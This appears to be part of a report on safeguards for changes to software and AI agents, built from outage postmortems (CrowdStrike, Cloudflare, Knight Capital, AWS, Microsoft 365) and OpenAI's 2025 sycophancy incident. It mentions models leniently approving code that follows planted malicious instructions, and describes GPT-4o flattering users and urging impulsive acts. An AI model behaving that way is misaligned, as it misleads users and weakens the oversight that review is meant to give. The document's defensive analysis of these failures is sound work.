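| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
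| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. But it made Claude's work worse, mostly by breaking programs that already worked. A reviewer that can only accept or reject changes could not break programs this way, though it could still reject good changes.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge their work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it than in a new one. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect, so a company can avoid much of this bias by starting a new conversation for the review. According to *Style, Not Self* (2026), much of Claude's apparent preference for its own code is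 a preference for documented code.

### Amazon adds a senior engineer

Amazon reportedly responded to its outages in March 2026 by requiring more human approval. One outage stopped customers from completing purchases on its main shopping site for about six hours. TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* says a faulty code release reportedly caused the outage.

The Financial Times then obtained a briefing note for an engineering meeting on 10 March. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning they affected a lot at once. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that a new rule required junior and mid-level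 engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon disputed that the meeting was exceptional, calling it "part of normal business", according to a post quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*. AI's share of the blame is also unclear. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, mentions several outages, only one of them related to AI-assisted coding.

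Amazon's reported rule depends on who made the change and with what tool, whereas Vercel's depends on what the change could break. Under Amazon's rule, a junior engineer needs senior sign-off to correct a spelling mistake with AI, but not to change payments code by hand, unless another rule applies. The rule also covers more work as engineers use AI for more of their code. By October, Amazon was putting less weight on the tool. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised guideline for engineers that stresses the outcome.

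DORA advises against adding approvals after an outage because they slow releases and make batches larger. This criticism applies less to Amazon if the senior engineer who approves a change works on the same team and knows the code. To tell whether the approval rule worked, Amazon would need to compare failure rates before and after it, and separate its effect from the effects of other repairs made at the same time.

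### More changes, the same reading speed

A rule like Amazon's also needs enough people to carry it out. If the airline's agent proposes fifty changes a day and each takes fifteen minutes to review, one day's changes take twelve and a half hours to review. The reviewer has to let a queue build up, or else skim the changes or approve them unread, which makes the approvals mean much less.

There are signs that human review of code is weakening. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as reviewers had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no detected AI use. The share of changes with no detected AI use that got a formal human review stayed at about 80%. Longer changes could explain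 part of the decline in comments, because the same number of comments would be spread over more lines. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said that when they remained uncertain about a change, they were more likely to withhold approval if AI had written it. This would mean that people apply stricter standards to AI-written changes, but the survey relies on self-reports, and the comment counts suggest that reviewers are paying less attention.

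Vercel's experience suggests that when reviewers have limited time to read, asking for fewer approvals is better than ending approval altogether. Its reviewers reached the risky changes sooner once they no longer had to approve every colour adjustment. But choosing which changes need a person's approval then becomes critical, because nobody will read a dangerous change that the sorter labels low risk.

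### The cost of waiting

Waiting for approval does the most harm when the change is a repair. In autumn 2026, AI tools were finding security flaws faster than companies could comfortably fix them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help its 3,000 staff patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Attackers can exploit a known flaw while its patch awaits approval. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams therefore don't always have time to test every update fully.

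Rushing also caused problems. In November, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly implemented patches to outages at banks and in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Steinhauer still defends the rush, comparing it to closing a cracked bridge, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse.

The outages don't show that human approval was the missing safeguard. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Approval given on that basis adds delay and little protection. The approver would learn more from a test on a copy of those systems, or a canary on a few machines. Time alone doesn't expose every fault either. Woodruff (2026) notes in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that the fix behind November's Microsoft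 365 outage had been live for over three months.

DORA advises making the normal process fast and reliable enough to use in an emergency, so that nobody has a reason to bypass it. The harm from a delay also depends on the change. If the airline holds the new round-trip rule overnight for a person to read, the old rule will lose more return flights that night. The airline can estimate how many from its own records before deciding whether the change should wait.

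## Automatic updates sent everywhere at once: CrowdStrike 2024 and Cloudflare 2025

Security companies release some updates too often for anyone to spend long approving each one. In 2024 CrowdStrike sent new descriptions of attacks to its customers' computers 10 to 12 times a day. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, rebuilds one of its bot-detection files every five minutes. Each company has sent a faulty file to its whole network or customer base at once and published a postmortem (a written account of the failure, its causes and the repairs).

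### CrowdStrike's missing value

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches for attacks on the computer where it runs. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. CrowdStrike tested new code automatically and manually, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection content went through fewer steps. An engineer filled in a template to describe suspicious behaviour, a program called the Content Validator checked the result, and the system sent it out in a data file. Customers could not delay these files.

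In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a template for attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. The template defined 21 fields, but according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. The mismatch was a latent defect that had no effect as long as every rule had a wildcard in the last field, because a wildcard matches anything and the sensor never needed the missing value.

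None of CrowdStrike's tests happened to trigger the fault. The 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test in March used a rule designed to match any possible value, the one kind of rule that could not trigger the crash. Four real rules then went live in March and April and worked as expected.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one with a specific value in the 21st field. The validator compared the rule with the template's definition, found 21 fields in both, and passed it. On customers' machines, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read past the end of the list into invalid memory, and crashed Windows.

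The file went out at 04:09 UTC and CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* (2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the file reached about 8.5 million machines in those 78 minutes. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres were using them. At a U.S. House hearing in September, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

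CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this protected only the machines that had not yet received it. The others had already saved it to disk, and the sensor's kernel component starts early each time Windows boots, so a machine could restart, load the same file and crash again. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) offered a manual workaround for machines that could not stay online long enough to download the correction. Someone had to start each one in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update.

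The easiest safeguard would have been to load the file on one Windows computer before sending it to anyone. The crash came the next time Windows notified the sensor of named-pipe activity, so a short test on one computer would have revealed it, even if nobody suspected the 21st field. It was also easy to check that the template and the code agreed on the number of fields, and CrowdStrike wrote that check on the day of the outage, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand. CrowdStrike had relied instead on the March stress test, the validator and the success of the earlier rules.

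CrowdStrike's build software now counts the fields, the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it, and the tests try a specific value in every field. Each new rule gets its own test, then goes to CrowdStrike's machines, then to early adopters, and then to wider groups, with time between stages for faults to appear. Customers can choose when they receive new rules. The internal stage should have caught the 2024 fault. If it hadn't, and the first outside group had held 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 computers would have crashed in the same 78 minutes.

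Similar protections had been used before. Swalwell told the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had caused similar crashes in 2007 and responded with gradual releases and a way to restore crashed systems automatically. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said he did not believe that treating detection content as code was yet an industry standard. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) has since required security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor them.

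### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score each request to a website by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model relies on a file of features, the traits of a request that it uses to predict this. A database query generates the file every five minutes, and in 2025 Cloudflare's systems sent each new version straight to every machine in the network.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on that database so that users could see the details of some tables they could already use. In its postmortem, Cloudflare (2025) explains that the query asked for a table's columns without saying which database to look in. Until then it had found only one set. Now it also found the underlying tables in a second database and listed their columns as well. The file normally held about 60 features and now held more than 200. (Cloudflare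 also says that the file "doubled", which does not fit those numbers.)

The program that handles requests, called a proxy, sets aside memory for up to 200 features. It checked the new file against this limit and returned an error. The next step in the code did not handle the error, so the program crashed and visitors got error pages. An older version of the proxy, which still served some customers, kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away real visitors.

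For a while the network kept failing and recovering. Cloudflare was rolling out the permissions change gradually across the database's machines, so each new file was good or bad depending on which machine ran the query. The pattern looked like an attack to the team. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down too. Once every machine had the new permissions, every new file was bad and the failure became constant.

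The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected a problem three minutes later. But the team did not focus on restoring an older file until 13:37. It stopped the automatic updates at 14:24 and had a good file in place everywhere by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. The remaining services recovered by 17:06. The team spent most of the three hours finding the cause. A canary would have shortened that search, because only the machines with the new file would have crashed, whereas an attack would probably have hit the others too.

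Cloudflare rolled out the permissions change in stages, but this did not prevent the damage. The database was working properly and returning accurate answers, so a canary test that checked only the database would have passed. The damage came from a file generated partly from the database's output, and Cloudflare sent that file out without stages. A company that stages a change also has to stage whatever the change automatically produces.

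For Cloudflare, the simplest check would have been to count the features before sending out the file and hold it back if there were more than 200. The proxy already checked the count, but only after the file had reached every machine, and it crashed when the count was too high. Keeping the previous file would have been enough to prevent the crash. Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), says that with sensible defaults the worst result would have been the loss of some fine-tuning in bot detection.

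Cloudflare's *Code Orange* follow-up of May 2026 describes the finished repairs. A new tool called Snapstone releases configuration and data files in stages, monitors network health and rolls back automatically. If a machine can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one, and if it has no old one, it lets traffic through. AI reviewers check all the company's code against written rules, including one that forbids the step that crashed the proxy, and request an extra human review when they find a possible violation.

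A file that changes every five minutes still leaves little time for a canary test. If Cloudflare followed Google's five-minute minimum for these tests, each file would be out of date before its test had finished. Five minutes is long enough to catch a crash, but may not be enough to notice that bot detection has become slightly worse. On the older proxy, a test that counted only error pages would have missed even the zero scores. Cloudflare could test only for crashes, or send files less often. In its repair plan, Cloudflare says that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

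### Why data needs the same gates as code

Code is the instructions a computer follows, and data or configuration is what those instructions read. Companies have long been stricter about releasing code than about changing configuration. Changing a setting seems safer than changing a program, and it is faster. Cloudflare's software releases had to pass several gates, starting with traffic from its own employees, but a configuration change could reach most of the network within seconds. Meyers told the House hearing that CrowdStrike's content updates "are not code" and that the company therefore had not treated them as code.

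He was right about the format, but the data determined what the code did. CrowdStrike's faulty code had passed through tests, a staged rollout and Microsoft's certification, and it ran for nearly five months without trouble. Certification tested the sensor with the data files that existed at the time. The file that crashed the sensor came later, and the two first ran together on customers' machines.

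The same gap would exist for an AI agent. A company that releases code carefully and settings quickly would probably release the airline agent's booking rule as a setting. If it tested the harness last month and only read the rule today, it would not know how the two behave together.

Cloudflare's outage is the closer precedent for self-modification. A program generated the file from a live database for a machine-learning model to use, then sent it out without human approval or the checks that code goes through. Cloudflare calls this "an automatic update to our Bot Management classifier". CrowdStrike's case is less similar because engineers wrote the rules, while software checked and distributed them. When the chairman of the House committee asked whether AI had decided to launch the update, Meyers replied that "AI was not responsible for making any decision in that process", according to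 the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024). He described the update as standard procedure, and CrowdStrike's postmortems mention no approval of the individual file.

These incidents differ most from self-modification in that neither file affected how the next one was made. Cloudflare's query started afresh from the database every five minutes, whereas a bad rule written by an agent can affect the rules the agent writes next.

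### Would human sign-off have helped?

CrowdStrike could have had someone read every update. At fifteen minutes each, a dozen updates a day would take three hours. But the reviewer would have seen a rule that filled in all 21 fields of a 21-field template. To find the fault, they would have had to compare the rule with sensor code from five months earlier, which they had no reason to do.

Cloudflare generates a new file 288 times a day, and reading a day's files at the same pace would take 72 hours. A reader might have done better here, since the bad file was more than three times its usual length. On its own, it could have passed for a list of ordinary features, but anyone who compared it with the previous version would probably have noticed the difference. A program can make that comparison every five minutes. Requiring approval for the permissions change would not have helped unless the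 reviewer knew about a badly written query in another system.

Cloudflare's next large outage, less than three weeks later, is a better test of human judgment because people deliberately made the change that caused it. Cloudflare (2025) explains in its postmortem of 5 December that engineers were protecting customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They were gradually rolling out a larger memory limit for inspecting requests when they noticed an internal testing tool could not handle it. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off using the configuration system, which reached every server within seconds.

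The engineers followed the standard procedure for switching off a rule, but nobody had used it on this type of rule before. Doing so triggered a coding error that had gone unnoticed for years. For about 25 minutes, the error affected 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served. A reviewer would have seen a routine request to turn off a tool that no customer needed. The gradual system, which the engineers were already using for the memory limit, would have shown the problem on a small part of the network first. Cloudflare had promised after the November outage to add that protection to configuration changes but had not finished the work.

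An outage in February 2026 makes a better case for sign-off, if the person approves the right thing. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare tells the rest of the internet how to reach those addresses. As part of the same repair programme, engineers were automating the risky manual job of removing blocks that customers no longer wanted. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the new program was supposed to request a list of blocks awaiting deletion. The request contained a mistake, so the program received a list of every customer's blocks and began deleting them.

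Code review and initial tests missed the mistake because they focused on customers removing their own blocks and did not cover the program acting by itself. The program worked through the list gradually, so it had withdrawn only about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it. Full recovery took until late that evening.

A reviewer could easily miss the error in the program's code, a blank value in a request, but would be much less likely to approve deleting every address block that customers had brought to Cloudflare. Sign-off would have worked better here if the program had paused before deleting anything and shown a person how many blocks were on its list. Cloudflare instead plans to add an automatic circuit breaker, which will halt changes that happen too fast or affect too many blocks until engineers have had time to investigate.

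## Faults that staged rollout and rollback did not stop: Knight Capital, AWS and Microsoft 365

A staged rollout would have limited the damage at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, but it helps less when the fault is already in place. In 2012 the broker Knight Capital installed new code a few servers at a time, then lost over $460 million because of old code on a server it had missed. Amazon Web Services (AWS) traced a 2025 outage to a timing fault already in its software, and Microsoft traced a November 2026 outage to an update that had been running since July. None of these companies could recover just by going back to the previous version, and Knight's attempt to do so made things worse.

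### Knight Capital removes the wrong code

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, took each customer order (a parent order) and sent out one or more child orders to fill it. The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new programme for small investors on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so its customers could take part. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated what went wrong. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

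Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, to turn on the new function, expecting Power Peg to be gone by then. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS, which created a latent defect in Power Peg, and never tested Power Peg again.

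From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag turned on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of the fault.

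Knight's staged installation did not reveal the fault because the exchange's programme did not open until 1 August. Before then, each stage could show only that the new code did no harm while nobody used it. A canary test on the day would also have been misleading, because the new version worked and the fault was in the old one.

While Knight's staff searched for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The previous version had been safe in July, when no order carried the flag. By 1 August some orders did, so the rollback spread the fault from one server to all eight.

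Knight could have prevented the loss in several simpler ways. The SEC concluded that a second technician's check could have found the missed server, and a program that compared the code on all eight servers would have found it too. Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not set them up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

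A spending limit could have stopped the trading even if nobody knew about Power Peg. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the program that sent the orders. Its monitoring tool relied on a person to watch it and didn't display the limits. SMARS also did not compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to have such controls.

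### AWS deletes its own directory entry

AWS rents computing services to other companies. Just before midnight on 19 October 2025, customers lost their connection to DynamoDB, its database service, in the Northern Virginia region. Computers find a service through DNS, which translates the service's name into numerical addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and software updates them without human approval because the correct addresses keep changing as machines fail or AWS adds new ones.

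AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two kinds of program share this work. The Planner monitors the machines that distribute DynamoDB's traffic and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines to use and how much traffic each should get. Enactors put the plans into effect. Three of them run independently in separate zones, so that updates can continue if one fails. The outage began when two Enactors got in each other's way:

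1. The first Enactor took a plan, confirmed that it was newer than the one in force, and started applying it to one address after another. It met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans. The second Enactor took one of these, applied it quickly to every address, and started a clean-up to delete plans that were much older.
3. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and the result was now out of date.
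4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one. This removed every address for the service.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so the next good plan could not repair them. Engineers identified the DNS problem in 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure.

Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. Human approval of each plan would not have prevented it. Every plan was reasonable when the Planner wrote it, and a person who approved the old plan would have had no reason to expect an Enactor to apply it so late. A second check of the plan's age immediately before each address changed would have been more useful, as would a rule against deleting any plan still in use. AWS turned off both programs worldwide after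 the outage and said it would fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

DynamoDB was working again by 2:40 a.m., but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. Much of the delay involved EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server and relies on DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. If a lease lapses, EC2 can't start new virtual machines on that server, though those already running are unaffected. Leases had been lapsing throughout the DynamoDB outage, and when it ended, the software tried to renew them all. There were so many that renewals timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

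AWS had no established procedure for this "congestive collapse". Engineers eventually limited new requests and restarted some of the management servers. This emptied the queues, and all the leases were back by 5:28 a.m. The repair then exposed a backlog in another system, which sends network settings to new virtual machines. Until 10:36 a.m., some new machines started without a working connection.

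### A July update takes down Microsoft 365 in November

Microsoft 365 includes Outlook email, Teams meetings and other office services. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, and that most users of Exchange Online, the email service behind Outlook, could not reach their mailboxes. Tsai (2026), in *Microsoft Outage*, quotes news reports of businesses, hospitals, police departments and schools looking for workarounds. Some doctors could not send patients updates on medication changes.

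The fault came from a July update to the gateway servers that carry Exchange Online's traffic. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that the update passed its load tests and ran worldwide without trouble. But it contained a defect in how processes shared a lock, which lets only one process at a time use a piece of data. Under heavy load, processes waiting for the lock used up a server's processor time and memory. The problem was worse on machines with more cores, which can run more processes at once, and Microsoft had run most of its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores. This is usually sensible, since software that copes on a slow machine normally copes on a fast one.

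A reviewer in July would have seen that the update had passed its tests, and could have found the gap only by asking which machines the tests had used. Other Windows users could not have given an early warning either. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, says the defect affected a configuration used by Exchange Online and was absent from standard Windows.

On 12 November, some gateway servers were out of service when Teams traffic moved to the Exchange Online gateways and North American use reached its daily peak. Microsoft says the combination was within normal operating limits and would have been harmless without the defect.

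A simplified example shows why all three mattered. Suppose 100 servers each handle 100 requests a second, and the defect freezes any server that reaches 135.

- Losing 14 servers raises the load on each of the others to 116.
- Ten per cent more traffic from Teams raises it to 128.
- A busy period that adds another 10% raises it to 141.

Any two of these conditions would leave the servers below 135, but all three together push them above it. When the first server freezes, the system sends its traffic to the other 85, and the load on each rises to 142. Each further freeze raises the load again. At Microsoft, automatic rerouting sent traffic from each frozen server to healthy ones, which then hit the same defect. Within two hours, over 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) adds that a containment system failed.

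Restarting the servers didn't solve the problem, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. Charles Lamanna, the executive who published an abridged version of the preliminary report, said that Microsoft's normal rollback, "flighting" (its term for staged release) and feature flags (switches that turn a piece of code on or off) could not quickly reverse the July update, which was several months old. Engineers instead wrote a new update that restored the old behaviour of that part of Windows.

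Microsoft's explanation changed over the following week. While it was still restoring service, it blamed a problem from an earlier network capacity upgrade that had surfaced after a recent network change. In its preliminary report of 15 November, Microsoft described the July defect and said that an unrelated issue the day before had removed nearly 14% of gateway capacity. In its final report, it attributed the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. After the preliminary report, Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) told readers that their email wasn't lost, but Microsoft disclosed in the final report that some messages had never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

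Microsoft said early on that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". A change that an AI system had made to itself could still fail in the same way, since the update would have passed the tests and run for three months whoever wrote it.

### Why a longer canary rarely finds a latent defect

The rule of three assumes that every task has the same small chance of failing. A latent defect breaks this assumption because it causes no failures until certain conditions occur, and then it may affect almost everything. If those conditions do not occur during a canary release, handling ten million requests is no more likely to expose the defect than handling ten thousand.

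What matters is how long the canary runs compared with how often the conditions occur. If they occur at random, once every T days on average, a canary that runs for t days has a 1 − e^(−t/T) chance of encountering them. For conditions that occur once in 100 days, the chances are:

| Length of canary | Chance of encountering the conditions |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.1% |
| 1 week | 7% |
| 30 days | 26% |
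| 300 days | 95% |

The last row uses the rule of three again, with days instead of tasks. No company can hold every update at 5% of its servers for most of a year. Even that wouldn't have been long enough to catch the fault in Power Peg, which Knight broke seven years before anything triggered it.

Creating the conditions that expose a fault is much faster than waiting for them to occur. Microsoft could have load-tested the July update on its largest machines with some servers switched off. Since the outage, AWS has been building tests of the process that restores EC2's leases, which its existing large-scale tests did not cover.

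These tests are easy to design after an outage, but knowing beforehand which conditions to combine is harder. Ten unusual conditions form 120 possible groups of three, and twenty form 1,140. A company can test the most likely combinations but will still miss some, so it also needs limits that work whatever the cause, like the one on Knight's account, which could have stopped the trading if the order router had enforced it.

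An agent that writes its own rules can build up latent defects the way Knight did. Suppose the airline's agent wrote a rule for a summer promotion and left it in memory when the promotion ended. The rule does nothing for a year. Then the airline reuses the promotion's code for a different offer, and the agent starts giving customers last summer's refund terms. Neither the old rule nor the new offer looks wrong on its own. Deleting rules the agent no longer uses would remove this risk and take less work than testing each new offer against every old rule.

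### Automatic recovery can spread a fault

Microsoft's rerouting system moved traffic away from a broken server regardless of why the server had failed. This helps when the server has a problem of its own, such as a failed disk, but it does harm when the traffic caused the failure, because the next server gets the same traffic and more.

AWS had a similar problem on the morning after its database failure. Its load-balancing service, which spreads connections across machines, automatically checks the machines' health and removes any that fail. New virtual machines were entering service before their network settings arrived, so they failed some checks and passed others. The service kept removing working machines and putting them back. The extra work slowed the health-check system and triggered an automatic failover, which removed more capacity. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52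 a.m., but customers' connection errors ended only after engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36.

A backup can also fail because its designers expected a different kind of fault. AWS had built its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if requests to that system failed. During the outage, the system instead returned invalid answers, which locked out legitimate customers.

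Automation caused or worsened two other large outages in the summer of 2026. In July, a faulty maintenance process removed critical network routes in one of Microsoft's cloud regions and disrupted services for several hours (w.media, *Microsoft Azure outage*, 2026). In August, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had an outage of almost eight hours. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that traffic reached a new peak and one component ran out of capacity. The program that should have added capacity was monitoring the wrong limit, and the failure spread to other parts of the system.

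Manual operation is still not a realistic alternative, because people could not keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date, and ordinary server failures are too common for someone to handle each one. The better remedy is to limit how much an automatic process can change before it stops. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. It is also improving its controls on new work so that they respond to the length of the queue.

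Turning some requests away can also stop a failure from spreading. In the example with 100 servers, rejecting 5% of the requests would have cut the load on each of the 86 working servers from 141 to just under 134, below the point at which they froze. Rejecting those requests would have been far better than losing four-fifths of the servers.

An agent that repairs itself needs similar limits. Suppose the airline's booking system slows down and some bookings fail. The agent adds a rule to its instructions to check each booking twice. The extra checks slow the system further, more bookings fail, and the agent adds a third check. Each rule looks like a sensible response to a failure, and would probably pass a test on a lightly loaded copy of the system. A limit on how many rules the agent can add in a day, or on how many requests it can send for each customer, would interrupt the cycle even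 if no one had diagnosed it.

### When the old version no longer fits

Rollback works best soon after a change, when the company knows what it changed and little else has changed since. The October 2025 outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud service was such a case. According to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, the cause was a faulty configuration, so Microsoft blocked further changes and restored the "last known good" configuration. The rollback succeeded, but Microsoft restored the network in phases, and the outage ended more than six hours after the rollback began. A company that relies on rollback to make changes safe without human sign-off should measure how long a full rollback takes.

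A rollback is much harder after three months, as with the July update. Restoring the earlier version would probably also have removed later fixes, some of which other software had begun to rely on. Feature flags help only if they still exist, and programmers often delete them once a change seems settled.

At AWS there was no bad release to undo, and an unintended rollback helped cause the outage. The slow Enactor reapplied an old plan, which the clean-up then deleted because of its age. Any system that both restores and deletes old versions needs a reliable record of which version is live. The same applies to an agent that cleans up its own memory.

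Restoring old instructions could also cause trouble for the airline. Suppose its agent has used the new round-trip rule for three months, and programmers have since changed the booking tool to expect both dates at once. The old rule sends only the outbound date. If an automatic monitor detects a rise in unrelated complaints and restores the old instructions, the agent may be unable to book any round trips. The old instructions passed every test when they were new, but nobody has tested them with the current tool.

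A company can reduce this risk by regularly testing its fallback version on a copy of the current system. If that version fails, the company can repair it before an emergency. The company can also set an expiry date, after which an old version has to pass the same gates as a new one. An expiry date would slow some rollbacks, so it makes sense only if there is another way to stop the damage in the meantime.

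Knight had such an option. It could have disconnected SMARS from the market, which would have worked whichever version was at fault. But Knight had no procedure that told staff when to do this, and SMARS kept sending orders while they looked for the cause. The airline's equivalent is to switch off the agent and send customers to human staff. Customers would wait longer, and the airline would need enough staff who still knew how to make a booking.

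## AI model updates that passed their tests and made the product worse

Outages like Knight's and Microsoft's are easy to notice because unwanted trades pile up or mailboxes stop opening, but an AI model can get worse while still answering every request promptly and without errors. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all released changes that had this effect in 2025, and Anthropic did again in 2026. People who tried OpenAI's new model before its full release even seemed to like it.

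### OpenAI trains ChatGPT to please

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what pleased them even when this was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

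OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

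Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it alone. But two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals.

| Weight given to user feedback | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
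|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 45% | 0.72 | 0.74 |

If one change adds 15 percentage points to the weight of feedback and another adds 30, the frank answer still scores higher than the flattering one under either change alone. When both are applied, the flattering answer scores higher and training pushes the model towards flattery, which only a test of the combined model could reveal.

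The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which, much like a canary test, gives two versions of a product to separate groups of users. Its A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the results favoured the new version. But OpenAI had just trained the model on ratings of the same kind, so good ratings were weak evidence that the product had improved. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would only have measured the same thing more precisely. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it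 had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Expert testers at OpenAI also spend time talking to each new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between this vague objection and the favourable numbers, and it released the update. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

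Human sign-off therefore didn't stop the update. An automated gate would have released it too, since the numbers were good. But the testers were the only check that found a problem, so a company that had stopped consulting them would have had no warning.

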